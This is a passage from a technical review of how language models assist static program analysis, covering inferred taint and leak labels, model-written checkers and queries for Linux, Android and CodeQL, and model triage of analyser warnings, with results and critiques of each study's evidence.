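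LATTE works backwards from sinks to sources. The model identifies possible sinks, and conventional analysis traces the data at each call to a sink back through the functions that supplied it. The model then identifies sources, and LATTE keeps only the call chains that contain one. Finally, the model inspects each remaining chain function by function, so it does more of the analysis than in IRIS.

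LATTE found 37 previously unknown bugs in real firmware, ten of which received CVE numbers. It also identified every relevant source and sink in programs from the Juliet test suite, but those programs are artificial, so the firmware results are better evidence.

### Labels for leaks

Source and sink labels do not help with every kind of bug. *ARQ* (2026), which presents a system for refining CodeQL queries, notes that conventional taint labels do not directly capture how long memory stays valid or which pointers refer to it. Detecting leaks requires knowing which statements acquire a resource, which release it, and which check that it exists.

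INFERROI, Wang and colleagues' system, prompts GPT-4 for these three labels. The prompt contains one Java method and instructions to work out the types of the objects, decide which could leak, and then list the lines that acquire, release or check each one. A simple program extracts the line numbers from the reply, and conventional code does the rest of the analysis.

The C function `load_config` illustrates the method, although INFERROI handles only Java. Line 2 would be labelled as acquiring `buf`, line 3 as checking it and line 8 as releasing it. INFERROI lists the paths through the control-flow graph, following each loop at most once. On each path it keeps a count that starts at zero, rises by one at an acquisition and falls by one at a release. The path that returns at line 6 ends with a count of one, so the method correctly reports a leak.

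Suppose a developer fixes the bug by freeing the buffer before the return on line 6. That route now ends at zero, but the harmless route that returns at line 4 still ends at one, because the count went up at `malloc` even though the allocation failed. INFERROI handles this by comparing the routes on each side of every labelled check. If every route on one side ends above zero and no route on the other side does, it assumes that the resource does not exist on the first side and ignores those routes. The check on line 3 meets this condition, so the false positive disappears.

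Wang and colleagues tested INFERROI on pairs of methods, one with a known leak and one with the fix. On 86 pairs from Android apps, it found 51 leaks and raised false alarms on 16 of the fixed versions. Infer found 37 leaks, also with 16 false alarms, and SpotBugs found six leaks and raised no false alarms. On a newer set of 784 pairs, INFERROI found 490 leaks with 153 false alarms, while PMD, another conventional analyser, found 341 with 40. Some of the INFERROI reports counted as false alarms were correct, because the supposedly fixed code still contained a leak.

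When asked directly for leaks in the Android code, GPT-4 found 57, slightly more than INFERROI, but raised 58 false alarms. When asked to work out the three kinds of label first, it found 49 leaks and raised 26 false alarms. INFERROI, which uses the route-counting analysis in place of the model's final judgement, found 51 leaks and raised 16 false alarms. On this test, the conventional part of the system mainly removed false alarms.

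INFERROI normally looks at one method at a time, but other analysers can use its labels. Wang and colleagues added its acquire and release labels for the search library Apache Lucene to CodeQL, which can follow a resource from one function to another. Reports rose from 34 to 49, and real leaks among them from 29 to 41. Precision hardly changed, going from 85% to 84%.

### When a label is wrong

When a missing source or sink hides a bug, the developer gets no warning that might reveal the gap. This probably happened in the mixed-label experiment, where Li and colleagues kept CodeQL's sources but replaced its sinks with GPT-4's. The number of path-traversal vulnerabilities found fell from 22 to 10. By their estimate, GPT-4's list contained 87% of CodeQL's sinks, but the ones it left out may have mattered a great deal.

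Labelling a harmless function as a sink can cause false positives. If a model labels a logging function as dangerous and data from 40 sources reaches it, that one mistake can produce 40 of them. Li and colleagues found that a few hundred labels can lead to thousands of routes between sources and sinks. *QLCoder* (2025), which tested IRIS on newer vulnerabilities, reports that some of IRIS's queries contained so many sources and sinks that they ran out of memory.

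GPT-4 labelled about 3.4% of the 230,000 candidates in CWE-Bench-Java as sources and a similar share as sinks, or roughly 130 labels per project in total. Its precision was a little over 70% in hand-checked samples, so an average project could have nearly 40 wrong labels.

The review at the end of IRIS is meant to remove the resulting false positives. When the model rejects a route, it must also identify whether the source or sink was wrongly labelled, and IRIS can then discard other routes that use the same label. This can remove many false positives at once, but a wrong decision can hide several real bugs. The review improved results for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B and made them worse for the smaller models.

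INFERROI overlooks a leak when it fails to label the call that acquires the resource, and reports a leak that does not exist when it fails to label the call that releases it. Five of its 16 false alarms on the Android code came from one method, `changeCursor`, which replaces one database cursor with another and closes the old one. Android's documentation describes the closing, but the method's name does not suggest it, and GPT-4 did not label the call as a release. Of INFERROI's labels on the Android code, 75% were correct, and it found 82% of the labels that human annotators had assigned.

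A permanent, shared list of corrected labels would only partly help. Li and colleagues counted the distinct labels that IRIS produced for each kind of weakness and found that more than half of the source labels, and more than half of the sink labels, appeared in only one project.

### Checking the labels

One way to catch mistakes is to ask the model more than once. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (Lin, 2025) describes AdaTaint, which picks out candidate functions using their names, comments and the project's change history. It then uses several prompts to ask a model whether each function is a source, a sink or neither, and takes the majority answer. A trained classifier later filters the analyser's warnings. Voting should remove errors that vary from prompt to prompt, but it is unlikely to help with a name like `changeCursor`,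 which could mislead the model every time.

Lin also lists a check that removes impossible routes as one of AdaTaint's main contributions, but the description of the method doesn't explain how the check works. The evidence for the system as a whole is weak. The abstract gives an 11.2% improvement in recall over baselines that include CodeQL and the analyser Joern, but neither appears in the main results table. In that table, AdaTaint using GPT-4 has 84.3% precision and 75.4% recall on two standard sets of test programs, slightly ahead of IRIS at 81.2% and 74.8%. Its largest recall gain over any tool in the table is 4.5 percentage points.

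Where a proof is possible, it is a stronger check. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) covers taint propagation labels, which describe how tainted data passes through a function. In its Go example, the function `ProcessReq` takes a logger and a web request, writes the request to the log, and returns an error if something goes wrong. A model's proposed label allows taint to flow only from the request to the logger. This label is correct only if taint cannot flow from the request to the returned value, from the logger to the returned value, or from the logger to the request.

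A conventional analysis then tries to rule out each one. It eliminates the first two because the returned value is always a constant. For the third, it examines the functions that `ProcessReq` calls. The parsing function never receives the logger, and pointer analysis shows that the logging function never changes the request. This proves the proposal sound without tracing taint through the complicated parsing code.

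Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services generated 97 such models for six large Go codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the methods they cover. With these models, their analyser could prove nine security properties for which it had previously run out of time. The proofs assume that the code has no data races, unsafe memory operations or reflection (code that inspects or changes the program as it runs). They also don't cover information that leaks through conditions, as in the `exit(1)` case that IRIS missed.

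The check catches only flows that the model left out. A proposal that every input reaches every output would always pass and then cause false positives, although none of the proven models caused any in these tests. The check also cannot confirm that a function is a sink, because that depends on whether the function does something dangerous with the data.

### Rules for particular points in a program

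A label describes what a function does wherever the program calls it. Agents can also infer narrower rules that apply at a particular line, such as that the two channel counts in the colour library Little CMS must be equal there. An agent that overlooks the wildcard assumes this rule without stating it, and the assumption is usually lost when the audit ends.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) first works out which inputs an attacker controls and what the program has to protect. Whenever its agent then judges a piece of code to be safe, it adds an assertion to the source, a line that signals an error if the condition the agent relied on is false. A fuzzer, which runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, tries to break the assertion. If it succeeds, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or whether the assertion was too strict and needs revising. In Little CMS,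 the fuzzer only has to produce unequal channel counts, which is easier than causing the memory error that may follow. CODE-AUGUR goes beyond static analysis because it runs the program, but it tests inferred specifications in a way that IRIS and INFERROI do not.

Luo and colleagues compared CODE-AUGUR with Claude Code, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 39 bugs planted for a US government competition, CODE-AUGUR found 33 and Claude Code 32. On 24 recently disclosed bugs, CODE-AUGUR found eight and Claude Code ten. CODE-AUGUR also found 76 bugs that were on neither list, compared with 38 for Claude Code. It cost about $45 per audit against Claude Code's $16, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work.

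Some of the finds came directly from the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 45 of CODE-AUGUR's 117 finds on the two sets began with a broken assertion, and most of the others came from the agent reading the code. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share was only about 30%, because the model had trouble keeping track of its rules over a long audit. In a separate search of widely used projects, CODE-AUGUR found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 16 of which developers had fixed or confirmed when the paper came out. Half of the 22 were in one program, the satellite-navigation service gpsd.

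An inferred rule can be useful even if it is not quite right. In gpsd, the agent wrote that the number of visible satellites must not exceed 184, the size of the array that holds them. More than ten drivers set that number directly from incoming data, and more than ten other functions rely on it when they read the array. After an outside report of a memory error, gpsd's developers first added a limit in only one of the functions that read the array. gpsd could still have violated the agent's rule after that fix, which would have shown that the cause remained. Over the next four months, the developers added limits in the drivers too. They then found that one type of receiver could legitimately report up to 230 satellites, so they enlarged the array, and the limit in the agent's rule had to be raised to match.

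## Models that write the analyser's rules

Labels and assertions add facts to an analysis that engineers have already designed. A model can also write the analysis itself, as a checker that an existing analyser runs to find a new kind of bug. The main attraction is lower cost. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one thorough scan by a language model could cost hundreds of dollars. The function `devm_kzalloc`, which drivers use to reserve memory, appears over 7,000 times in about 5,400 files. Once a model has written a checker for misuse of this function, the analyser can examine every call on an ordinary processor.

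A checker also gives the same warnings each time it runs on the same code, whereas a model's answers may vary between runs. An engineer who finds a mistake in the checker can correct it for every later run, but until then the checker repeats the mistake everywhere.

### How KNighter turns a fix into a checker

KNighter starts from a past change to the kernel that fixed a bug. In one example, a driver called `devm_kzalloc` and used the result straight away. The function returns a null pointer if it cannot reserve the memory, and using that pointer can crash the system. In simplified form, the fix added the two marked lines:

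```c
    buf = devm_kzalloc(dev, size, GFP_KERNEL);
+   if (!buf)
+       return -ENOMEM;
    buf->host = host;
```

The model receives the change, the developer's message and the full text of the changed function. It first describes the bug pattern, which here is code that uses the result of `devm_kzalloc` without checking it for null. It then writes a plan for detecting the pattern, and finally the checker. The prompts include a template, nine helper functions and three worked examples, which took about 40 person-hours to prepare.

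As the Clang Static Analyzer follows each path, it calls the checker's functions when certain events occur. One function runs after each call to `devm_kzalloc` and marks the returned memory as unchecked. Another runs at each branch and changes the mark to checked if the branch tests the pointer for null. A third runs at assignments and records when two pointers refer to the same memory. The last runs at memory accesses and issues a warning if the memory is still marked unchecked.

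If the checker doesn't compile, KNighter gives the model the compiler's error messages and up to five attempts to repair it. KNighter then runs the checker on the old and new versions of the files that the fix changed. The checker is "valid" if it gives fewer warnings on the new versions than on the old ones, and fewer than 50 on the new ones. If the checker fails this test, KNighter starts again from the description of the pattern, up to ten times in all.

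KNighter next runs each valid checker on the whole kernel, and a model inspects five of the warnings. A checker counts as "plausible" if it gives fewer than 20 warnings or if at most one of the five is a false positive. Otherwise, the model revises it. For example, an early version of the `devm_kzalloc` checker warned about a driver that tested its pointer with `if (unlikely(!pmx))`. The checker did not recognise the test inside `unlikely`, which only tells the compiler that the condition will rarely hold. A revised checker must stop giving these false positives and still distinguish the original buggy code from the fixed code.

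### What the checkers found in Linux

Yang and colleagues ran KNighter on 61 fixes for ten kinds of bug, using o3-mini, a model from early 2025. KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 of the fixes, at about $0.24 per fix. Of the 39 checkers, 26 were plausible immediately and another 11 were plausible after revision.

Sixteen of the 37 plausible checkers reported no bugs. A model sorted the warnings from the other 21 and kept 90, of which the researchers judged 61 to be real, a false discovery rate of 32%. That rate depends heavily on the sorting. In a separate sample of 79 warnings from the valid checkers, only seven were real.

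In total, the checkers found 92 new kernel bugs that had gone unnoticed for 4.3 years on average. Maintainers confirmed 77 of them, which is stronger evidence than the researchers' own judgement, and fixed 57. Sixteen received CVE numbers. Thirty of the 92 were found by checkers based on a further 100 fixes for null-pointer bugs, so checkers based on the original 61 fixes found 62, or about one per fix.

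Yang and colleagues also ran Smatch, a conventional analyser with checks written for the kernel, and it found none of these bugs. One reason is that Smatch had no record that `devm_kzalloc` can return null. They did not measure how many bugs KNighter misses that Smatch finds.

KNighter produced no valid checker for 22 of the fixes. The model misunderstood the bug in only two of these cases and made a poor plan in seven. In the other 13, the checker's code did not implement the plan correctly. Across all attempts, 207 checkers compiled and ran but failed to distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code, and 173 of those gave no useful warning on either version. This failure is hard to notice without a known bug to test on, because a checker that misses every bug produces the same output as a good checker running on clean code.

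### Android checks from a written description

KNighter needs a past fix, but a team may want to enforce a rule without having one. Developers can add their own checks to Android lint, the standard analyser for Android apps. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could write such checks from short descriptions of 113 existing rules. One rule warns against giving a secure random-number generator a fixed seed, which makes its output predictable. To implement it, the model has to choose which part of an app to scan, call the right lint functions, and work out how to recognise a fixed seed. A generated check succeeds if it compiles and passes the tests that came with the original.

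The researchers first gave the models only the description and allowed five separate attempts. They then allowed one attempt and up to four repairs, and provided extracts from lint's documentation and the error messages from the compiler and the tests.

| Model | Passed, description only | Compiled, with repairs and documentation | Passed, with repairs and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69 of 113 | 112 | 96 |
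| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 of 113 | 112 | 85 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43 of 113 | 104 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 36 of 113 | 107 | 64 |

When the model was given only the description, the most common cause of compilation failure was calling lint functions that do not exist or misusing real ones. Adding error messages and documentation removed most of these mistakes, but the documentation did not make checks that compiled more likely to pass their tests.

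Among the checks that compiled but never passed, 87% missed code that they should have flagged, and more than half of those flagged nothing. All 16 of Gemini's remaining failures were of this type, and five further calls to the model fixed none of them. As with KNighter, the hardest part was writing logic that recognises the bug. Checks that had to scan more than one kind of file or code had a pass rate of 55%, compared with 72% for those that scanned only layout and configuration files.

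A developer working from a description alone could expect fewer passes than Gemini's 96. The models never saw the tests, but they did see the messages from failed tests, which a developer without tests could not supply. That developer also could not easily tell which of five attempts had worked, and a single attempt by Gemini passed only 34% of the time. Each rule also has fairly few tests, 2.6 on average, and they catch false positives only where they include clean code.

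The quality of the description also matters. Fakorede and colleagues had excluded 35 other rules because the description left out something the tests required, or because the tests depended on neighbouring rules. With repairs and documentation, the models passed only 12% of these rules.

### Queries over a graph of the code

The analyser Joern stores a program as a code property graph, which combines the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the data and control dependences. Engineers search the graph with queries. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write these queries. Unlike KNighter, LLMxCPG writes new queries for each piece of code it examines, so it has to call the model every time.

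The queries pick out a route from a possible source to a possible sink. Joern then adds the code that influences this route, and a second trained model labels the resulting extract vulnerable or safe. In one example, the method reduces an 85-line function from a wireless driver to 18 lines. The extract keeps the length of an incoming packet, the test on that length and the call that uses the length.

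Training made a large difference to whether the queries ran. DeepSeek-v3, a general model from 2024, wrote valid queries for 132 of 1,278 test samples, while the trained model did so for all 1,278. In one typical mistake, DeepSeek-v3 wrote a query for calls whose entire text is `print`, which finds nothing because the text of a call includes its arguments. The query should have searched for calls to a function named `print`.

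A valid query can still search for the wrong thing. Three security experts examined 50 of the trained model's queries. In the 25 cases where the final label was right, 76% of the queries matched the actual vulnerability. In the 25 where the label was wrong, 40% targeted a different kind of weakness, and another 32% targeted the right kind but missed context that the second model needed.

On 80 functions from the PrimeVul dataset, LLMxCPG found 18 of the 40 vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms. On SVEN, a dataset the researchers had not used for training, it had 95% recall but only 56% precision. Its F1 there was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the best of four older systems, but half of the SVEN samples are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every sample would score 0.67. Lekssays and colleagues also set a different threshold for each dataset, using 20 labelled examples, which may partly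 explain why the system missed many vulnerabilities on PrimeVul and raised many false alarms on SVEN.

Other systems write reusable queries for CodeQL. *QLCoder* describes a system in which a model drafts queries from the public record of a known vulnerability. The system runs each draft and gives the model the results. Its queries had an F1 of 0.7, compared with 0.073 for CodeQL's own queries and 0.048 for IRIS. The comparison favours QLCoder, because only QLCoder has a description of the vulnerability it is looking for.

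### Close copies of one bug

A checker derived from one fix may recognise only close copies of the original bug, and KNighter's design encourages this. A checker for every function that might return null would be more useful than one for `devm_kzalloc`, but it would need to identify all those functions. Yang and colleagues chose narrow patterns because the model could implement them more reliably. The revision stage also favours narrow checkers, because it responds only to false positives. A valid checker that gives fewer than 20 warnings across the kernel counts as plausible, even if it gives none.

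Close copies of a fixed bug can still be worth finding in a codebase with as many similar drivers as Linux. One fix moved the call that frees a network device to the end of a driver's removal function, because the function was using the device's data after freeing it. The checker made from this fix found the same mistake in another driver, which became CVE-2025-21715. The checkers may find much less elsewhere. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, an independent comparison, found that checkers made from 18 of KNighter's fixes detected none of 110 known vulnerabilities.

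A checker can also copy the form of a fix without capturing the reason for it. *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in a graphics driver that reads entries `i` and `i + 1` of an array. On its last pass, the loop could read one entry beyond the end, and the fix made it stop one step earlier. KNighter's checker warned about any access to entry `i + 1` that had no suitable `if` test around it, so it also warned about the fixed loop.

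Their system, SemWeaver, revises a checker using information from inside the analyser, such as the control-flow graph. The revised checker calculates the largest index that the loop can reach and compares it with the size of the array. It was right on all 114 small variants of the loop, which had different names, sizes and ways of writing the limit, while the checker from KNighter's own revision process was right on 56. Yi and colleagues had drawn on these variants while refining the checker, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would do as well on unfamiliar code.

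The gains were smaller across 39 checkers from KNighter's published files. At the start, 15 warned about both the buggy and the fixed code and 24 warned about neither. With GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model, making the edits, SemWeaver got eight of the 24 silent checkers to warn about the buggy code. But only five of the 39 ended up warning about the buggy version alone, compared with two for KNighter's revision process and eight for SemWeaver without the internal information. Yi and colleagues therefore did not show that the extra information makes checkers better at distinguishing buggy code from fixed code.

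Broadening a checker can also make it flag code that has already been fixed. With SemWeaver, the total number of warnings on fixed code rose from 73 to 123. Of those 123, 73 came from one checker that had given no warnings until the model removed a restriction. The same checker then gave 74 warnings on the buggy version.

Some systems check directly whether a rule is too narrow. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) presents MoCQ, which writes queries for Joern and CodeQL. The model must generalise any query that MoCQ's validator detects is too specific, and remove any false positives. MoCQ produced 46 new patterns and found 25 new vulnerabilities. The system in *Antiproof* (2026) learns its queries from a dataset of vulnerabilities instead of a single fix.

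### Writing a rule instead of a program

In *TyPatch*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) argue that the model should describe the bug and leave the analysis code to a conventional tool. They studied another missing check after `devm_kzalloc`, where the driver stores the result in a structure and then copies it to a second pointer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote ten plans and ten checkers. All 20 plans identified the missing check and all 20 checkers compiled, but only two checkers distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code. One failed checker recorded the unchecked memory under one key and looked it up under another, so it lost track of the memory when the driver copied the pointer.

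With TyPatch, the model writes only a short rule. In this rule, the result of `devm_kzalloc` starts as "maybe null" and becomes "non-null" on the branch where a test has ruled out null. Using the pointer while it is still "maybe null" is a bug. The researchers built a single analyser, shared by every rule, that follows the pointer through structures, copies and function calls.

Wang and colleagues ran both systems on 38 of KNighter's fixes and counted the warnings before any model had sorted them:

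| System and model | Fixes that gave a usable checker or rule | Tokens used to write them | Warnings | Correct warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNighter, GPT-5.5 | 27 of 38 | 7.3 million | 4,804 | 15 | 0.31% |
| TyPatch, GPT-5.5 | 31 of 38 | 0.9 million | 4,584 | 214 | 4.67% |
| KNighter, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23 of 38 | 9.9 million | 2,178 | 58 | 2.66% |
| TyPatch, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 25 of 38 | 1.0 million | 1,735 | 158 | 9.11% |

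KNighter's precision here is far below the 68% in its own evaluation, which included only warnings that a model had kept. Newer models do not seem to have made KNighter much more reliable at writing checkers. It succeeded on 71% of these fixes with GPT-5.5, compared with 64% of the original 61 with o3-mini.

In a larger run with 100 fixes and three models, TyPatch found 559 distinct bugs in Linux, of which developers have confirmed 121. Some were nearly identical to the bug that had been fixed. For example, a fix that added a null check after a call to `skb_clone` in one network driver led to a mobile-broadband driver that was missing the same check after the same call. Others were less similar to the original bug. A fix in a sound driver made sure a function set its return value on every path, and the resulting rule found a video driver that could return a byte it had never received.

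Wang and colleagues compared all 249 rules from this run with the original fixes. They judged that 236 preserved the essential relationship between the object, the operations on it and the bug. Of these, 159 matched the fix in every detail they checked, and the other 77, about a third, covered functions or conditions beyond those in the fix. The rule format cannot express some bugs, including those that depend on numerical limits, such as the array loop in the graphics driver.

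The broader search produced many false positives. Only 8% to 9% of the warnings in the larger run were correct, depending on the model. When TyPatch used GPT-5.5 in the comparison with KNighter, three broad rules produced 2,729 of its 4,584 warnings. One of these rules produced 1,753. It came from a bug that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, but the rule treated the operations as a simple sequence.

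## Models that judge an analyser's warnings

Fewer than one in ten of the warnings in TyPatch's larger run were correct, so a developer would have to read about a dozen to find one bug. Conventional analysers in industry can be wrong just as often. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports that more than 90% of warnings are false in the advertising division of Tencent, a Chinese technology company whose own analyser, BkCheck, scans every change that programmers submit. A developer reads each warning and, if it looks false, passes it to a second reviewer, who checks that decision. Xueying Du and colleagues interviewed five developers and reviewers, who put each reading at about ten minutes, so a false warning takes up to 20 minutes of work.

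Triage by a language model is meant to spare developers some of this reading. A developer loses 10 or 20 minutes when the model keeps a false warning, but when it dismisses a real one, it hides a bug that the analyser had already found.

### What the model sees

At a minimum, the model receives the text of the warning and a few lines of code around it. Most systems add the route from source to sink and the functions along it, and some let the model ask for further definitions. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, give an example from the OWASP Java Benchmark, a collection of small test programs:

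```java
valuesList.add("safe");
valuesList.add(param);
valuesList.add("moresafe");
valuesList.remove(0);
bar = valuesList.get(1);
```

The value `param` comes from a web request, and the program later puts `bar` into a database query. CodeQL warns that a visitor could change the meaning of the query. The warning is false because removing the first item leaves `param` at position 0 and `"moresafe"` at position 1, and `bar` takes the item at position 1. CodeQL tracks only that tainted data entered the list and that something from the list reached the query. A model can follow the positions and dismiss the warning, although it could also reach the same answer from the word "moresafe" alone.

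Many other false positives describe a route that no real execution could take. To decide whether a path is feasible, the model has to collect the conditions along it and work out whether they can all hold at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, illustrate this with an invented example, adapted here:

```c
void check_range(int mode, bool skip, int n) {
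    if (skip) return;
    if (mode == 1) assert(n > 0 && n < 100);
    if (mode == 2) assert(n > 0);
}
void handle(int mode, bool skip, int n) {
    check_range(mode, skip, n);
    if (n <= 100 && !skip)
        use(n);
}
```

An attacker controls `n`, and `use` is the sink. An `assert` stops the program if its condition is false. To reach `use`, `n` must be at most 100 and `skip` must be false, so `check_range` does not return early. If `mode` is 1, `n` must then be between 1 and 99, and if `mode` is 2, between 1 and 100. For any other `mode`, `check_range` tests nothing, so `n` can be any number up to 100, including a negative one. The warning is therefore false only if `use` is safe for negative numbers. A model that infers from the name `check_range` that `n` has been checked will dismiss the warning too early.

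### From LLift to BugLens

LLift (2024) works on one kind of bug in the Linux kernel, the use of a variable before it has a value. Another function often sets the variable, but only under some conditions. LLift asks a model to find the functions that might set the variable and summarise what they do. It then discards a candidate bug if the conditions the bug depends on cannot hold.

LLM4SA, also from 2024, addresses the more general question of whether a warning is a false positive. Its prompt contains the warning, the functions that call the suspect code or are called by it, and hundreds of lines of context. Its developers reported 81% precision and 94% recall, mostly for memory bugs. LLM4PFA (2025) focuses on path feasibility. Conventional analysis extracts the conditions along the reported path, and an agent looks up the code needed to interpret them before deciding whether execution can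 reach the sink from the source.

BugLens (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the judgement into stages. In the first, the model is told to ignore every check in the code and work out what would happen if an attacker could set the tainted value to any number. Some warnings are harmless even then. For example, kernel code often adds a timeout to a clock counter, and the sum may overflow, but the kernel compares times in a way that allows for this. With OpenAI's o3-mini, this stage removed 60 of 98 false warnings from the kernel's sound drivers and none of the 22 real bugs.

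The model then examines the checks it had ignored. It works out the conditions for reaching the dangerous operation, traces the tainted value backwards to find code that restricts it, and states when each restriction applies and what range it leaves. Finally, it decides whether the bug can still occur within that range. The prompts include worked examples of mistakes that models tend to make, such as confusing testing a value with replacing it. Suppose `u` equals `v + 1`. If the program stops whenever `u` is negative, `v` must be at least −1 in the code that follows. If the program instead forces `u` into the range 0 to 100, only `u` changes, and `v` can still be anything.

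Li and colleagues applied BugLens to 251 warnings from Suture, an analyser for Linux drivers. Only 24 were real, a precision of 0.10. BugLens kept all 24 and nine of the false ones, raising precision to 0.72. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed four of the 24 as false positives. Analysing a warning took about two minutes and cost about $0.10 or less.

On the 120 sound-driver warnings, the stages and worked examples kept o3-mini from dismissing real bugs. When Li and colleagues simply asked the model whether each warning was a real vulnerability, it dismissed 18 of the 22 real bugs. It dismissed ten with the stages but no worked examples, and none with the full system. The team wrote the worked examples in response to mistakes they had seen BugLens make, so the result probably overstates how well BugLens would do on unfamiliar code.

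BugLens's results also depended heavily on the model. The full system dismissed 12 real bugs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked the simple question, Claude had dismissed only one real bug but kept 51 false warnings. The extra structure removed most of the false warnings, but it also led Claude to dismiss more than half of the real bugs.

### Adding context to the prompt

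ZeroFalse tests how much the contents of the prompt matter. For each CodeQL warning about Java code, it shows the model every step of the reported path, the code between the steps, and CodeQL's note on what each step does. It also adds 10 to 20 short rules for that kind of weakness, for example on which operations look like sanitisers but are not. It compares this with a simpler prompt, similar to the path review in IRIS, that gives only the warning and, for real projects, five lines of code on either side of each step.

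On 58 warnings from seven real projects, the full prompt raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.621 to 0.955, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.615 to 0.372. The figures fit only if recall means the share of false warnings removed, although Iranmanesh and colleagues define it as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities. On that reading, GPT-5's recall of 0.914 means that it removed 32 of the 35 false warnings, and its precision of 1 means that it dismissed none of the 23 real ones. Gemini also dismissed no real bugs, but it removed only eight false warnings. The small open model gpt-oss-20b removed 33, but its precision of 0.868 implies that it also dismissed five real bugs.

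The test is small, and 29 of the 35 false warnings came from two projects that had no real ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled the warnings by comparing them with the fix for one known vulnerability per project, so they could have counted a warning about a genuine bug elsewhere as false. They also tested models on 1,974 warnings from the OWASP benchmark, where Grok 4 did best with an F1 of 0.912. However, the benchmark's programs contain strings like "moresafe", which makes them a poor guide to real code.

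Extra context can also mislead a model if the analyser is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions with notes styled as analyser output. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (false assurances), and others that an existing check was missing (false alarms). False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. False assurances reduced the share of real vulnerabilities detected by 11 points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. True notes raised accuracy by only two points.

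Liu and Gao tested single functions, not triage of real warnings, but the danger applies to any prompt that includes an analyser's claim that a value is safe. Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model on functions with false assurances. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

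### The Tencent comparison

Du and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of plain prompts and more elaborate systems. They collected 433 BkCheck warnings from September 2024 to June 2025, of which Tencent's reviewers had judged 105 real and 328 false. The warnings were for using a null pointer, dividing by zero, and reading or writing beyond the end of an array. Four models each judged every warning three times, and the majority verdict counted.

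In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of real bugs that the model kept (its recall) and the second is the share of false positives that it removed:

| Model | Plain prompt | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% / 45% | 84% / 84% | 75% / 98% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% / 26% | 72% / 89% | 88% / 94% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 62% / 52% | 65% / 96% | 79% / 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% / 29% | 86% / 92% | 86% / 95% |

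The plain prompts did little better than chance. Keeping a random 66% of the warnings would retain about 66% of the real bugs and remove about 34% of the false warnings, so the two percentages would add up to about 100%. They add up to 109% to 114% for the plain prompts and 173% to 182% for LLM4PFA.

Better prompts closed only part of the gap. When Du and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 examples of real and false warnings, it removed 72% of the false positives and kept 74% of the real bugs. When they told it to reason step by step, it kept 94% of the real bugs but removed only 25% of the false positives. The researchers suggest that these models may already reason in steps without being told to.

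#### What a few points of recall cost

LLM4PFA with GPT-4o removes 98% of the 328 false positives, leaving about seven, but it also discards about 26 of the 105 real bugs (a recall of 75%). With Claude Opus 4, it removes 94% of the false positives, leaving about 20, and discards about 13 real bugs.

With Claude instead of GPT-4o, developers would therefore read about 13 more false warnings and keep about 13 more real bugs. At 10 to 20 minutes per false warning, each extra bug takes less than half an hour of reading, which most teams would probably accept. The comparison between LLM4SA and LLM4PFA with GPT-4o is less clear. LLM4SA keeps about nine more real bugs but leaves about 46 more false warnings, so each extra bug takes roughly one to two hours of reading.

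According to the study, Tencent's managers would want a recall of at least 90%, which no version of LLM4PFA or LLM4SA reached. The researchers conclude that a model could replace one of the two rounds of human review but not both. That seems reasonable if a person still reads the warnings that the model dismisses, because otherwise the 13 bugs that Claude discards would be missed.

#### Why accuracy misleads

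Du and colleagues also tested four older systems based on neural networks trained to recognise vulnerable code. One of them, LineVul, called every warning false and so discarded all 105 real bugs. Its accuracy was still 0.76, because 328 of the 433 warnings were false. GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an accuracy of 0.50.

Dismissing every warning would score even higher on Tencent's full stream, where more than 90% of warnings are false. Its accuracy would be above 0.90, close to the 0.93 or 0.94 that LLM4PFA achieved on the study's sample. Accuracy gives equal weight to dismissing a real bug and keeping a false warning, so the score depends less on real bugs as the share of false warnings rises.

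The proportion of false warnings also affects precision. Suppose LLM4PFA with Claude works equally well on 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are false. It would keep 88 of the 100 real bugs and 54 false warnings, so its precision would be 62%, compared with 83% in the study. Only 12 of the 858 warnings it dismissed would be real, so a manager who checked 50 of them at random would have about an even chance of finding no mistakes.

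#### Time and money

The models took between 2.1 and 109.5 seconds per warning and cost between $0.0011 and $0.12. LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 took about 17 seconds and cost $0.12 per warning, or about $52 for all 433. With DeepSeek-R1, it took nearly a minute but cost only $0.0025. Reviewers would need about 127 hours to read every warning once and the false ones twice, at ten minutes per reading. Even the most expensive model costs very little compared with the reviewers, so a team has little reason to choose a cheaper one that discards more bugs.

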